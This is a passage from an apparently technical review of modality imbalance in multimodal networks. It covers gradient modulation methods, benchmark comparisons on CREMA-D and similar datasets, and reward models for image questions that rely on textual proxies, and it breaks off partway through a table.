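Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, found that even the faster modality does worse in a joint network than it does alone, so learning speed can't be the whole explanation. They compared networks trained on sound or images alone with the two branches of a joint network. The datasets were CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing six emotions, and Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound, which contain everyday actions and sound events.

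| Dataset | Training method | Sound | Images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | separate | 62.2% | 68.2% | – |
| | joint | 59.6% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| | disentangled | 63.1% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | separate | 48.7% | 54.6% | – |
| | joint | 43.4% | 48.7% | 64.5% |
| | disentangled | 52.9% | 60.1% | 74.8% |
| VGGSound | separate | 45.1% | 30.7% | – |
| | joint | 43.2% | 20.6% | 47.9% |
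| | disentangled | 47.1% | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Joint training made both branches worse on all three datasets. On CREMA-D, the image branch lost over 31 points and the sound branch lost less than 3, as one would expect if sound had crowded out images. On Kinetics-Sounds, however, both lost between 5 and 6 points.

Wei and colleagues argue that fusion weakens the gradient to every encoder. Suppose that in a two-class problem, sound contributes 1 to the margin and images contribute 2. Trained alone, the sound encoder would receive a gradient of 0.27 and the image encoder 0.12. When the network adds their scores, the margin is 3 and both encoders receive a gradient of 0.05. This cuts the sound encoder's gradient by more than four-fifths and the image encoder's by more than half. The reduction grows during training as both encoders improve.

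This is the same shared pull that causes gradient starvation, and here it affects the stronger modality as well as the weaker one. Fusion weakens the pull on one modality only when the other supports the right answer. If the images had contributed −2 instead, the margin would have been −1 and the pull on sound would have risen to 0.73. Fusion therefore weakens training most on examples that both modalities already classify correctly, where a strong gradient is least needed.

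One remedy, disentangled gradient learning, trains the encoders separately from the fusion module, which combines their outputs. To train the sound encoder, it sets the image features to zero and calculates the loss from sound alone, then does the reverse for images. Gradients from these losses update only the encoders, while those from the joint loss update only the fusion module and the final classifier.

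On CREMA-D, blocking only the joint loss's gradient to the encoders raised accuracy from 65.1% to 73.3%. Blocking only the single-modality gradients to the fusion module raised it to 74.2%, and blocking both raised it to 77.5%. Some of this gain came from tuning the weight on the single-modality losses. The reported result uses a weight of 4, and with a weight of 1 the full method reached 73.4%.

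These gains don't show which account is right, because separating the encoders would also stop a quickly learned modality from suppressing a slower one. An experiment with two copies of the same modality could distinguish the accounts. Neither copy is inherently faster to learn, so the greedy account predicts that neither will be consistently neglected, whereas the fusion account predicts that both encoders will be worse than one trained alone. Wu and colleagues built networks of this kind but reported only the balance between the copies.

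Another useful test would be to freeze the encoders after joint training and train a new decoder on each. A branch of a joint network may score badly by itself because the final classifier was trained on both inputs together. If a new decoder restored the sound encoder's accuracy, the encoder would have learned enough, and the classifier would be the cause of the apparent under-training.

Some evidence suggests that weaker gradients aren't the main cause of the drop on Kinetics. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which should cancel most of the effect of consistently smaller gradients. Yet adding sound to images lowered accuracy by 2.9 points with Adam and by 1.2 points with ordinary gradient descent. Overfitting explains this result better. Weaker gradients may matter more on CREMA-D,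 where Wei and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

The modality a network learns fastest may not be the most useful one. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDMP* that networks learn sound faster than images on the CREMA-D video dataset, although images alone give better accuracy. Equalising the two modalities' contributions to the score improved accuracy, but the best result came when sound contributed only 0.71 times as much as images. On AVE, another video dataset, sound was both faster to learn and more accurate. Equalising the contributions there made the network worse, so an unequal split is not in itself a fault.

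### Attention that settles on one modality

Transformers could in principle avoid this problem because attention can weight each modality differently for every example. An attention layer compares a query with a key computed from each piece of the input, then gives more weight to the pieces whose keys match best. If the sound in a video is poor, the layer could give the images more weight.

*RollingQ* (Ni, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that attention often fails to adjust to how informative each modality is. On Kinetics-Sounds, a network that combined sound and images through attention scored 67.0%, compared with 68.0% for one that used fixed weights. The attention network gave most of its attention to sound for nearly every video, even when the sound was replaced with random noise.

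They explain this as a self-reinforcing cycle. At the start of training, both modalities receive about the same attention. Once one has slightly better features, the network learns to match its query to that modality's keys. The attention weight also multiplies part of the gradient that reaches each encoder. If sound gets 80% of the attention and images get 20%, this factor is four times as large for sound. The sound encoder then improves faster, so sound gets even more attention. Unlike the weakening that Wei and colleagues describe, this mechanism actively favours the modality with better features.

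The noise test is weak evidence that attention was failing to adapt, because the network had never seen noise during training and so had not been trained to avoid it. The lower accuracy on ordinary videos is better evidence, though a one-point difference is small. Ni and colleagues' remedy rotates the query towards the neglected modality's keys when the imbalance becomes too large. This improved accuracy on several datasets, which supports their explanation.

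### Gaps and conflicts in large multimodal models

Large multimodal models usually start from a language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so they may handle images worse than text even when the two aren't competing. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi et al., 2025) tested this with tables presented as either text or images. The model had to read out the numbers between two cells. It was trained on sequences of 5 to 10 numbers and tested on sequences of 25 to 30. After 80,000 training examples, it got 80% of the long sequences right when trained and tested on text, but 20% when trained and tested on images.

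Gradient starvation can't explain this gap, because each example contained only one version of the table. The model had learned a procedure that extended to longer sequences in text but not in images. Training it to transcribe the table before answering helped much more than mixing text and image examples. Combining all three kinds of training kept most of the benefit without requiring the model to write out the transcription. A short period of extra training on text narrowed the remaining gap. The tasks were synthetic, and the method depended on training the model to write out its reasoning.

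Other tests give a model conflicting evidence and record which modality it follows. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, replaced the sound in videos, for example pairing a church bell with a dog's bark, then asked separately about the picture and the sound. Two of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, answered only 1–4% of the sound questions correctly, while their accuracy on the pictures barely changed. A model that always described the picture would score about as low, so these scores don't show that the two models couldn't interpret the sound. Given the original videos without sound, Gemini still answered 59.2% of the sound questions correctly, presumably by guessing from the picture. False captions also misled all four models.

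A model's preference for text or images depends heavily on how researchers present the evidence, although results like these have led them to describe models as biased towards one or the other in general. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models an image, a sound and a sentence that conflicted with one another. The image was either a photograph of an animal or a picture of a written sentence naming it, and the sound was either a recording of the animal or a spoken sentence. They tested each model on all four combinations, and following the image was the most common response in 18 of the 20 cases.

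The form of the evidence still made a large difference. When the sound was a spoken sentence, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photographs 49.7% of the time but pictures of sentences only 12.7% of the time. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed spoken sentences 25.4% of the time but animal recordings only 0.9% of the time. Piao and colleagues suggest that image encoders mostly learn to recognise scenes, while many audio encoders start out as speech recognisers. If so, the models rely on whatever information each encoder makes most available, but the researchers haven't tested this by changing the encoders.

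*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) removed the difference in form by presenting written passages either as text or as images of text. It tested 13 models on pairs of passages that contradicted each other and the model's prior beliefs. On one dataset, reversing the order of the passages changed the preferred modality in eight models, seven of which favoured whichever passage came last. When OmniVinci consistently followed one of the passages, it followed the image in about 93% of cases if the image came last, but only about 18% if the image came first. It had almost no preference on the other dataset. In both orders and on both datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image and the two LLaVA models favoured the text.

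If a model's preferred modality changes with the order of the inputs, under-training of one modality can't be the whole explanation, because the model must be able to extract the answer from both. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example within a single image. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to locate a photograph of a street in Virginia that had been edited to include the words "Bondi Removals". It placed the street in Sydney, more than 15,000 kilometres away. When the prompt warned about conflicting evidence, the model used the scenery instead and was wrong by 5.5 kilometres. It could have used the scenery the first time, but the first prompt led it to rely on the words.

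### When one modality is only a proxy

In most of these experiments, both modalities carry legitimate evidence. For example, someone's voice and face both help to show whether they are angry. A network that relies on the voice alone makes more mistakes, but it has still learned the intended task of recognising anger. By contrast, a reward model that scores answers only on their wording has learned a proxy.

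Wu and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits comes closer to that case. Each training example paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. The colour strongly predicted the label in the training data but predicted it poorly in the test data. The ordinary joint network scored 45%, compared with 99% for a network that received only the grey images. Rebalancing raised the joint network's score to 91%. By then its grey branch alone was 99% accurate, so the remaining errors came from averaging its prediction with the coloured branch's. Here, rebalancing preserved the influence of a proxy that the designers would have wanted to remove, though balance is a sensible aim when both modalities are useful.

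The analogy also fails when the intended signal is a relation between two inputs. Wang and colleagues note that some tasks, such as checking whether sound and pictures are synchronised, are impossible with one modality alone. Likewise, training each encoder separately could make a reward model for captions worse. The caption encoder would learn to detect odd wording, the only useful signal it could find alone. The image encoder would learn nothing, because both captions in a pair come with the same photograph.

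## Gradient modulation as a remedy and as a test

If one modality lags because another has already reduced the shared error, slowing the leading modality should let the other catch up. Gradient modulation does this by rescaling or redirecting gradients during training. It can improve accuracy, and it can also test the competition account if it changes nothing else that matters. But the best-known version also adds noise to the gradients, and on one dataset the noise alone produces most of the improvement.

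### One update, step by step

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for networks in which a sound encoder and an image encoder feed one linear classifier. Because the classifier is linear, its score for each class is the sum of a part from sound, a part from images and a constant. The method adds half the constant to each part, then converts the two parts into probabilities separately to estimate what the network would predict from each modality alone.

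For each batch of examples, the method adds up the probabilities that each modality gives to the correct labels. If these are s^u for modality u and s^v for the other, the ratio

$$\rho_u = \frac{\sum_i s_i^u}{\sum_i s_i^v}$$

is above 1 when u leads. The method then multiplies the gradient of u's encoder by

$$k_u = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha \rho_u) & \text{if } \rho_u > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

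where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

For a batch of four clips from CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, a model might assign the correct emotions probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 from sound, which add up to 2.4. From images, it might assign them 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The ratio of sound to images is 2, so with α = 0.5, modulation multiplies the sound encoder's gradients by 1 − tanh(0.5 × 2), or about 0.24, and leaves the image encoder's unchanged. If a weight in the sound encoder has a gradient of 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001, modulation reduces the gradient descent step from 0.0002 to about 0.000048.

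The gradient from a random batch differs somewhat from the gradient over the whole training set, and this random error may help networks generalise. Scaling down the gradient also shrinks the error, so the method adds Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the original error. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.05, scaling would cut it to 0.012 and the added noise would bring it back to 0.051. The noise does more than restore the error that scaling removes, because the method also adds it to the image encoder, whose gradient is not scaled. There the standard deviation would rise from 0.05 to 0.071.

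Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, changed the multiplier to 1 − α tanh(ρ − 1). The original rule nearly halves a modality's gradient as soon as it is slightly ahead, while the new one acts gradually. With α = 0.5, the multipliers are:

| Ratio | 2022 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
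| 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

They also proposed an adaptive form of modality dropout, which randomly withholds a modality during training. Their version withholds only the leading modality, and does so more often the further ahead it is. When sound is missing, the network's error depends on images alone, so sound can't weaken the image encoder's gradient.

Scaling works less directly. It doesn't change the image encoder's update on the current step, but it slows the sound encoder, which leaves more error for the image encoder to learn from on later steps. In the earlier two-layer model with a separate path for each feature, the strong feature ended up contributing 91 times as much as the weak one. Multiplying the gradients on the strong path by one-third would make both effective weights grow at the same rate and reduce that ratio to 3 to 1. If real networks behave like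 that model, modulation should greatly reduce neglect.

### Whether the scaling causes the gain

On CREMA-D, Peng and colleagues' joint network scored slightly below a network trained on sound alone, which reached 52.5%. Images alone gave 41.9%. They compared several ways of training the joint network:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 51.7% |
| Randomly withholding images | 53.3% |
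| Randomly withholding sound | 54.4% |
| Gradient-Blending | 56.8% |
| Gradient scaling without noise | 59.0% |
| Noise without gradient scaling | 60.2% |
| Gradient scaling and noise | 61.9% |

The noise doesn't depend on which modality is ahead, yet it produced a larger gain by itself than the scaling did. Scaling without noise still helped by about seven points, as the competition account predicts. But a slower sound encoder may also overfit less, which would explain the gain under Wang and colleagues' account. The dropout results also fit that account, since withholding the weaker modality helped almost as much as withholding the stronger one. Slowing the image encoder instead would have been a useful control, because if that had helped too, rebalancing couldn't be the whole explanation.

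Another experiment gives better evidence that joint training leaves encoders under-trained. Peng and colleagues froze the encoders of a joint network trained on VGGSound and fitted a new classifier to each. Both encoders still did worse than encoders trained alone, and the gap was larger for the image encoder. The shared classifier therefore can't be the only cause of the low single-modality scores. Gradient modulation with added noise improved both encoders, the image encoder more than the sound encoder, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of modulation and noise in this experiment. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't fully close the gap with separate training.

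Comparing optimisers is another way to test whether gradient scaling matters. Adam largely cancels constant changes in gradient size, so only changes in the multiplier during training, or the added noise, should have much effect. On CREMA-D, the full method gained 4.9 points with Adam and 10.2 with ordinary gradient descent. The smaller gain with Adam is expected if scaling matters, but the gain that remains could easily come from the noise.

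### Why a larger gradient for the slow modality helps little

The competition account suggests an even simpler remedy, scaling up the lagging modality's gradient. *PMR* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tried this on CREMA-D. It raised accuracy only slightly, less than slowing the leading modality did.

The error the two modalities share may explain why. Suppose sound contributes a margin of 3 on one clip and −1 on another, while images contribute almost nothing. The pull on the image encoder is 0.05 for the first clip and 0.73 for the second, so it learns about 15 times as much from the clip that sound gets wrong. Multiplying the image gradient by four scales both pulls equally and preserves that ratio. If sound had made only a third as much progress, its margins would be 1 and −0.33, and the pulls would be 0.27 and 0.58, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Slowing sound therefore changes how much the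 image encoder learns from each clip relative to the other.

Fan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They compared the gradient each encoder received from the joint loss with the gradient it would have received from a loss on its own predictions. The angle between the two grew sharply during training but stayed below 90 degrees.

Their method gives the slow modality a separate loss, calculated from prototypes. A prototype is the average of an encoder's outputs for one class, such as angry faces. The method turns an example's distances from the prototypes into class probabilities, then trains the encoder to bring each example closer to its class's prototype. This loss's gradient doesn't depend on what the other modality predicts. The further the modality lags, the more weight this loss gets, up to a limit. During the first few epochs, the method also penalises confident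 predictions by the faster modality.

On CREMA-D, a model trained on sound alone scored 54.4%, one trained on images alone 58.0%, and one trained jointly on both 53.2%. The prototype method reached 61.1%, and 60.3% without its penalty on the faster modality, so most of the gain came from the separate loss. Disentangled gradient learning also relies on a separate loss.

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning*, change both the size and the direction of the gradient. They attach a small classifier to each encoder and track how quickly its accuracy improves. They then multiply each modality's gradient by the other modalities' share of the total improvement. If text improves by three points while sound and video improve by one each, the multiplier is 0.4 for text and 0.8 for each of the other two. An additional loss term pushes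 the joint classifier's gradient towards a weighted average of the directions of the separate classifiers' gradients.

They tested this on IEMOCAP, another dataset of emotional speech, instead of CREMA-D. Text, the best single modality, scored 65.4%, joint training scored 70.7%, and the tuned method scored 75.4%. With fixed settings, modulating only the gradient's size or only its direction gave 72.4%, and modulating both gave 73.7%. Direction therefore seems to matter about as much as size. However, joint training had lowered the sound and video encoders' scores on the separate classifiers by only about 1.5 points each. Recovering that loss can't easily explain a gain of nearly five points in the joint score, so the method may also improve how the network combines its inputs.

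### Unequal contributions can be better

Slowing whichever modality leads makes sense only if the other has something to add. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, drop the goal of equal contributions. They estimate a modality's contribution by replacing inputs with zeros. For two modalities, sound's contribution to the score is

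$$\phi_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{images}) + f(\text{sound})\right]$$

This also works for networks that mix the modalities in early layers, whose output doesn't split into separate parts.

The method then compares the current gap between the modalities with the average gap so far. Suppose the average log-probability of the correct label is 0.8 higher for sound than for images, while the running average of this gap is 0.5. With a strength of 1, the multiplier for sound is exp(−(e^0.8 − e^0.5)), or 0.56, and the multiplier for images is 1.17. If the gap stays at 0.8, the running average gradually rises to 0.8 and both multipliers return to 1, so the method stops correcting a gap that holds steady.

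In their version of CREMA-D, training on sound alone gave 62.6% accuracy, images alone 75.9% and both together 61.1%. Adaptive modulation raised joint accuracy to 78.5% and shifted the network towards images, the more informative modality. When the researchers isolated each modality's contribution, the accuracy of images rose from 22.7% to 57.9%, while that of sound fell from 57.1% to 48.6%.

They confirmed this shift by using a linear predictor to estimate the outputs of single-modality networks from the joint network's internal features. The predictor left 76% of the variation in the image network's outputs unexplained before modulation and 51% afterwards. For sound, the unexplained share rose from 46% to 66%. On AV-MNIST, which pairs degraded pictures of digits with sound, both shares fell, so modulation helped the network use both modalities there instead of changing which one it favoured.

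*Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (Xu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the usual approach by strengthening the gradients of the modalities that contribute most. A modality's score depends on how much worse the predictions become without it, how far its accuracy is from 100% and how fast it is improving. Suppose removing sound lowers the log-probability of the correct label by 0.9 and removing images lowers it by 0.2, with accuracies of 60% for sound and 30% for images. Ignoring recent improvement, sound scores 0.36 and images score 0.14. At a neutral setting, the method would multiply the gradient for sound by 1.55 and the gradient for images by 1.45, giving the larger boost to the modality already ahead.

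This approach reached 79.3% on CREMA-D. If suppression of the weaker modality were the main obstacle, helping the leading modality should hurt performance. But the result doesn't clearly refute that explanation, because a modality with a high score isn't always the most accurate, and the full method also compresses the modalities' features, most strongly for those that contribute least.

A network with several tasks may need a different balance of modalities for each. In *MOSAIC*, Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify the style, place, activity and personal relationship in clips of everyday Japanese conversation. Video was the best single modality for place and activity, and sound was the best for style and relationship. Rebalancing every task in the same way would force the network to rely on poor evidence for some of them.

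MOSAIC gives each modality its own attention heads and weights, and lets modalities exchange information only at certain layers. It repeatedly measures how much each modality helps with each task, then scales the task's gradient for that modality's weights accordingly. If text is of little use for identifying places, errors about places hardly change the text weights. The average score, from 0 to 1 with every class weighted equally, was 0.529 for sound alone, 0.583 for the best conventional fusion network and 0.657 for MOSAIC. MOSAIC's score fell to 0.601 without the task-specific scaling, which suggests that the scaling matters, but Chowdhury and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on one dataset.

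### Changing the starting point or part of an encoder

Modulation during joint training may come too late if one encoder already has a large lead. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the encoders separately before combining them. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a small initial advantage grows until one encoder dominates, so giving the slower encoder a head start can prevent this. Too long a head start could instead leave the other encoder behind.

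On CREMA-D, the researchers trained the sound encoder separately for five epochs and varied how long they trained the image encoder. Extending the image encoder's separate training from one epoch to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. They did not modify gradients during joint training, so the starting point made a large difference, though some of the gain may come from the image encoder's many extra updates. To choose a schedule without trying them all, they pause training of whichever encoder holds more information that the other lacks. They begin joint training when the information available only from combining the modalities peaks.

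Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025) object in *AIM* that a single multiplier applies equally to every layer of an encoder, although the layers learn at different speeds. Slowing the leading encoder may hold back layers that are still undertrained. AIM divides each encoder into four blocks and uses a learned mask to find the poorly trained weights in each. It trains those weights further, and intervenes most at the depths where the modalities differ most.

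In tests on CREMA-D, a model trained on sound alone scored 63.2% and one trained on images alone scored 68.2%. Joint training scored 67.5%, and AIM raised this to 81.3%. But the jointly trained encoders were already fairly good on their own, scoring 58.7% for sound and 66.6% for images. AIM raised these scores to 63.0% and 69.2%, about what separate training achieves. The encoders improved by about four and three points, while the combined score rose by 14. Much of AIM's benefit probably comes from getting the two sets of features to work together better, rather than from correcting neglect.

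### Whether the gains survive better baselines

Five of these studies report enough results on CREMA-D to compare their baselines. The rows name the method that each study introduced:

| Study's new method | Sound alone | Images alone | Joint training | On-the-fly modulation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-fly modulation, 2022 | 52.5% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 61.9% | – |
| Prototypes, 2022 | 54.4% | 58.0% | 53.2% | 57.7% | 61.1% |
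| Adaptive modulation, 2023 | 62.6% | 75.9% | 61.1% | 68.2% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive dropout, 2024 | 61.4% | 50.9% | 66.9% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Modulation within encoders, 2025 | 63.2% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 81.3% |

Baseline scores differ between papers by more than most of the claimed improvements. Ordinary joint training scored higher in 2024 than the best modulated network did in the 2022 paper that introduced the method. Even with the same batch size and learning rate, the joint network scored 51.8% in that paper and 64.7% in Wei and colleagues' extension. Scores from images alone range from 41.9% to 75.9%, partly because the studies prepare the videos differently. For example, Peng and colleagues used one frame per clip, while Fan and colleagues used three. Which modality is stronger therefore depends on how the videos are prepared as well as on the dataset.

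On-the-fly modulation always did better than joint training, but in two of the studies it did worse than discarding the sound and training on images alone.

Older methods also gained much less over joint training when Shen and colleagues compared them in a single table than they had in the original papers. On-the-fly modulation gained 1.5 points instead of 10.2, the prototype method 1.1 instead of 7.9, and adaptive modulation 2.7 instead of 17.3. Some other methods kept large gains. One that trains the modalities alternately reached 79.7%, and the combination of gradient scaling and adaptive dropout reached 75.1%. The test set has only 744 clips, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of clips, and the smallest gains could be due to chance.

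Tuning explains some of the variation. In the 2024 paper, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 lowered the joint baseline from 66.9% to 61.9%. Fan and colleagues raised theirs from 53.2% to 59.8% just by switching to Adam, a bigger gain than they got from on-the-fly modulation. Peng and colleagues found that Adam made their baseline slightly worse, so no single setting is always best.

The gain from modulation also depends on how the network combines its features. In the 2024 paper, gradient scaling added 7.7 points to a network that concatenates the features, but only 2.6 to one that sums the modalities' outputs. Fan and colleagues define summation as adding the two modalities' class scores. With a linear classifier, this can represent the same functions as concatenation. If the 2024 paper uses the same definition, competition between modalities can't explain why the two baselines differ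 by six points, or why modulation helps one so much more than the other.

All these comparisons come from teams promoting their own methods. A fairer test would give every method the same tuning budget, repeat each run several times and include joint training with added noise as a baseline. The evidence so far suggests that joint training often leaves useful information unused and that several interventions recover some of it. How much of that loss comes from competition for gradient is uncertain.

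### What the methods require

All of these methods require the user to specify in advance which parts of the input to treat as separate channels. On-the-fly modulation also needs an output that splits into one part per channel. The prototype method needs separate encoders, and adaptive modulation needs a way to blank one channel while keeping the others. Video clips with a soundtrack meet these conditions easily.

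Designers also need a reason to want the model to use the slower channel. Fan and colleagues tested their prototype method on the coloured and grey digits that Wu and colleagues had used, where colour is a proxy. Grey images alone gave 99.3% accuracy, coloured images alone 60.4% and joint training 58.4%. The method raised joint accuracy to 77.2%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy lost by adding the coloured images. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, discarding the coloured images would have worked better than rebalancing.

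A reward model for written answers rarely meets even the first condition, because flattery and accuracy occur in the same sentences and pass through the same encoder. A multiplier on that encoder's gradient therefore slows the learning of both. Flattery is also hard to blank out without changing the rest of the answer. Engineers could give a known proxy such as length its own branch, or reweight the training examples to make it less predictive, but proxies that nobody has thought of would stay in the main encoder.

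The caption task has two channels, but modulation would still fail if the network scored them separately and added the scores. Both captions in a pair come with the same photograph, so the image encoder's gradient would be exactly zero whatever the multiplier. The image encoder can learn in a network that combines the inputs earlier. But matching a caption to a photograph also requires a good caption encoder, so slowing that encoder would delay learning of both the intended signal and the proxy.

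### Why balance can't remove a fully redundant proxy

Suppose designers found a way to modulate the two signals themselves, and it worked perfectly, so that wording and the match with the photograph each add 3 to the score gap between the right caption and the wrong one. On a new pair where the wrong caption reads better, wording contributes −3 and the match contributes 3, so the gap is zero and the model can only guess.

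A split in which the match contributes 4 and wording contributes 2 would rank that pair correctly, while the reverse split would rank it wrongly. Both splits give a gap of 6 on every training pair, so they have the same loss. On-the-fly modulation would push either split back towards equal contributions.

Designers therefore still have to remove the proxy or add examples in which it disagrees with the intended signal. Modulation could reduce the number of examples they need. If a network had learned both signals, a small set of conflicting pairs might be enough to retrain its last layer, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. A network that had never learned to match captions to photographs would need enough pairs to learn how.

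## Reward models that score by easy features

Li and colleagues tested reward models that score answers to questions about images. They removed the images and measured what changed. This is the most direct test so far of whether a reward model learns an easy proxy when the intended signal is harder to extract.

### Training and testing without images

The study used three datasets. VLFeedback has about 79,000 training prompts, each with four answers that the model GPT-4V compared. POVID has about 16,000 prompts, and each rejected answer is a good answer with false details inserted. RLHF-V has about 5,000 prompts, for which people corrected the errors in a model's answers.

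Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, a model that already handled images and text. They then repeated the training without images. The table shows how often each model ranked new pairs from its own dataset correctly:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
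| no | no | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 |

The text alone nearly determines the labels, and the last row shows that a model trained with images does almost as well without them on familiar data. The images may still have influenced the scores, because a weaker feature can change the scores without changing the ranking, as with the digits and photographs in Shah and colleagues' test.

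Some of the cues in the text are easy to identify. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to reject answers that contained irrelevant description. Length was another cue, but its direction varied by dataset. The chosen answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a rule of picking the shorter answer would work on most of POVID but fail on most of RLHF-V. Length wasn't the main cue, though, because the text-only models lost only a little accuracy on test sets balanced so that chosen and rejected answers were equally likely to be longer.

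### Unfamiliar data

Next, Li and colleagues tested each model that used images on the other two datasets:

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar data to 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The model trained on POVID scored perfectly on its own test set but slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

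The model trained on VLFeedback transferred best, but the dataset's size doesn't explain why, even though it is by far the largest. Cutting the training set to 3,000 prompts only lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data from 79.3% to 78.8%. Each prompt has four answers, so 3,000 prompts can still provide up to 18,000 pairs. That makes the comparison of dataset sizes close to equal for POVID but less so for RLHF-V.

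A fall in accuracy between datasets could have other causes, such as different standards for what makes an answer good. To test for reliance on text, the researchers used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test sets into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked incorrectly. They measured the accuracy of the corresponding model with images on each group. Accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data.

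Some of this gap may arise because some pairs are harder than others. If two answers are almost equally good, or the label is wrong, any model is likely to fail, so two models can make many of the same errors even if they use different features. To estimate how large a gap this could produce, we can assume that both models are right 68% of the time, that neither does worse than chance on any pair, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. The gap is largest when both models always get about 36% of the pairs right and guess at random on the rest. The model with images would then be right on 77% of the pairs that the text-only model ranks correctly and 50% of the others, a gap of 27 points.

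Difficulty could therefore explain much of the average gap, but probably not all of it. A larger gap requires pairs on which both models are usually wrong. A shared proxy would produce such pairs, but so would datasets whose labels follow conflicting standards. Li and colleagues didn't control for difficulty. They could have done so by training another model on the test dataset's own training pairs and setting aside the test pairs it still got wrong.

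They also varied the number of patches into which the model divided each image. Using more patches, which makes visual detail easier to extract, left accuracy on familiar data unchanged but generally improved it on unfamiliar data, except for the model trained on VLFeedback. This fits the idea that a feature's availability affects whether a network uses it. But the improvement was modest, and the gap between the two kinds of pair hardly shrank when the maximum number of patches rose from 6 to 12.

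### Giving more weight to pairs that text can't explain

Gradient modulation slows or speeds up a whole encoder. Li and colleagues instead change how much each training pair counts. They train a text-only model alongside the main one and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L}$$

where L_text is the text-only model's loss on that pair and L is the main model's loss. The text-only model is discarded after training.

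Suppose the main model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one in two different pairs, so its loss on each is 0.31. In the first pair, the wording also favours the chosen answer, and the text-only model's score gap is 3. The text-only model's loss is therefore 0.05, which gives the pair a weight of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.31), or about 0.13. In the second pair, the wording favours the rejected answer, and the text-only model's gap is −1. Its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.81, so this pair counts six times as much as the first.

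The formula also limits the damage from wrong labels. If both models strongly disagree with a label, both losses are high and the weight is only about 0.5. But if the two models give identical scores, the weight is exactly 0.5 on every pair, so the method doesn't emphasize any pair over another. It can therefore strengthen a model's use of images only if the model has already begun to use them.

Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while on familiar data it fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gap between pairs the text-only model ranked correctly and those it ranked wrongly shrank in all six combinations. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Since the training pairs had not changed, many of the original errors must have come from how the models learned from the pairs, not from missing information in them.

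The researchers then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The reweighted model did better than the ordinary one in all nine comparisons. In three of them, the answers chosen by the ordinary model scored lower than the answer model did by itself. On one benchmark, for example, the answer model scored 43.4 by itself, 39.9 when the ordinary RLHF-V reward model chose its answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted one did.

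### Removing the question from mathematical solutions

The same kind of test works for text if researchers can remove parts of the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to math problems. These models learn to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, using labels for individual solutions or steps instead of comparisons.

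They had one model write several solutions to each problem and a reward model choose the best. In other tests, they removed the question or replaced it with the wrong one. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks for a strong solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a weak one, Llama-3.2-1B, each with a different reward model:

| What the reward model received | Strong solver, best of 16 | Weak solver, best of 8 |
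|---|---|---|
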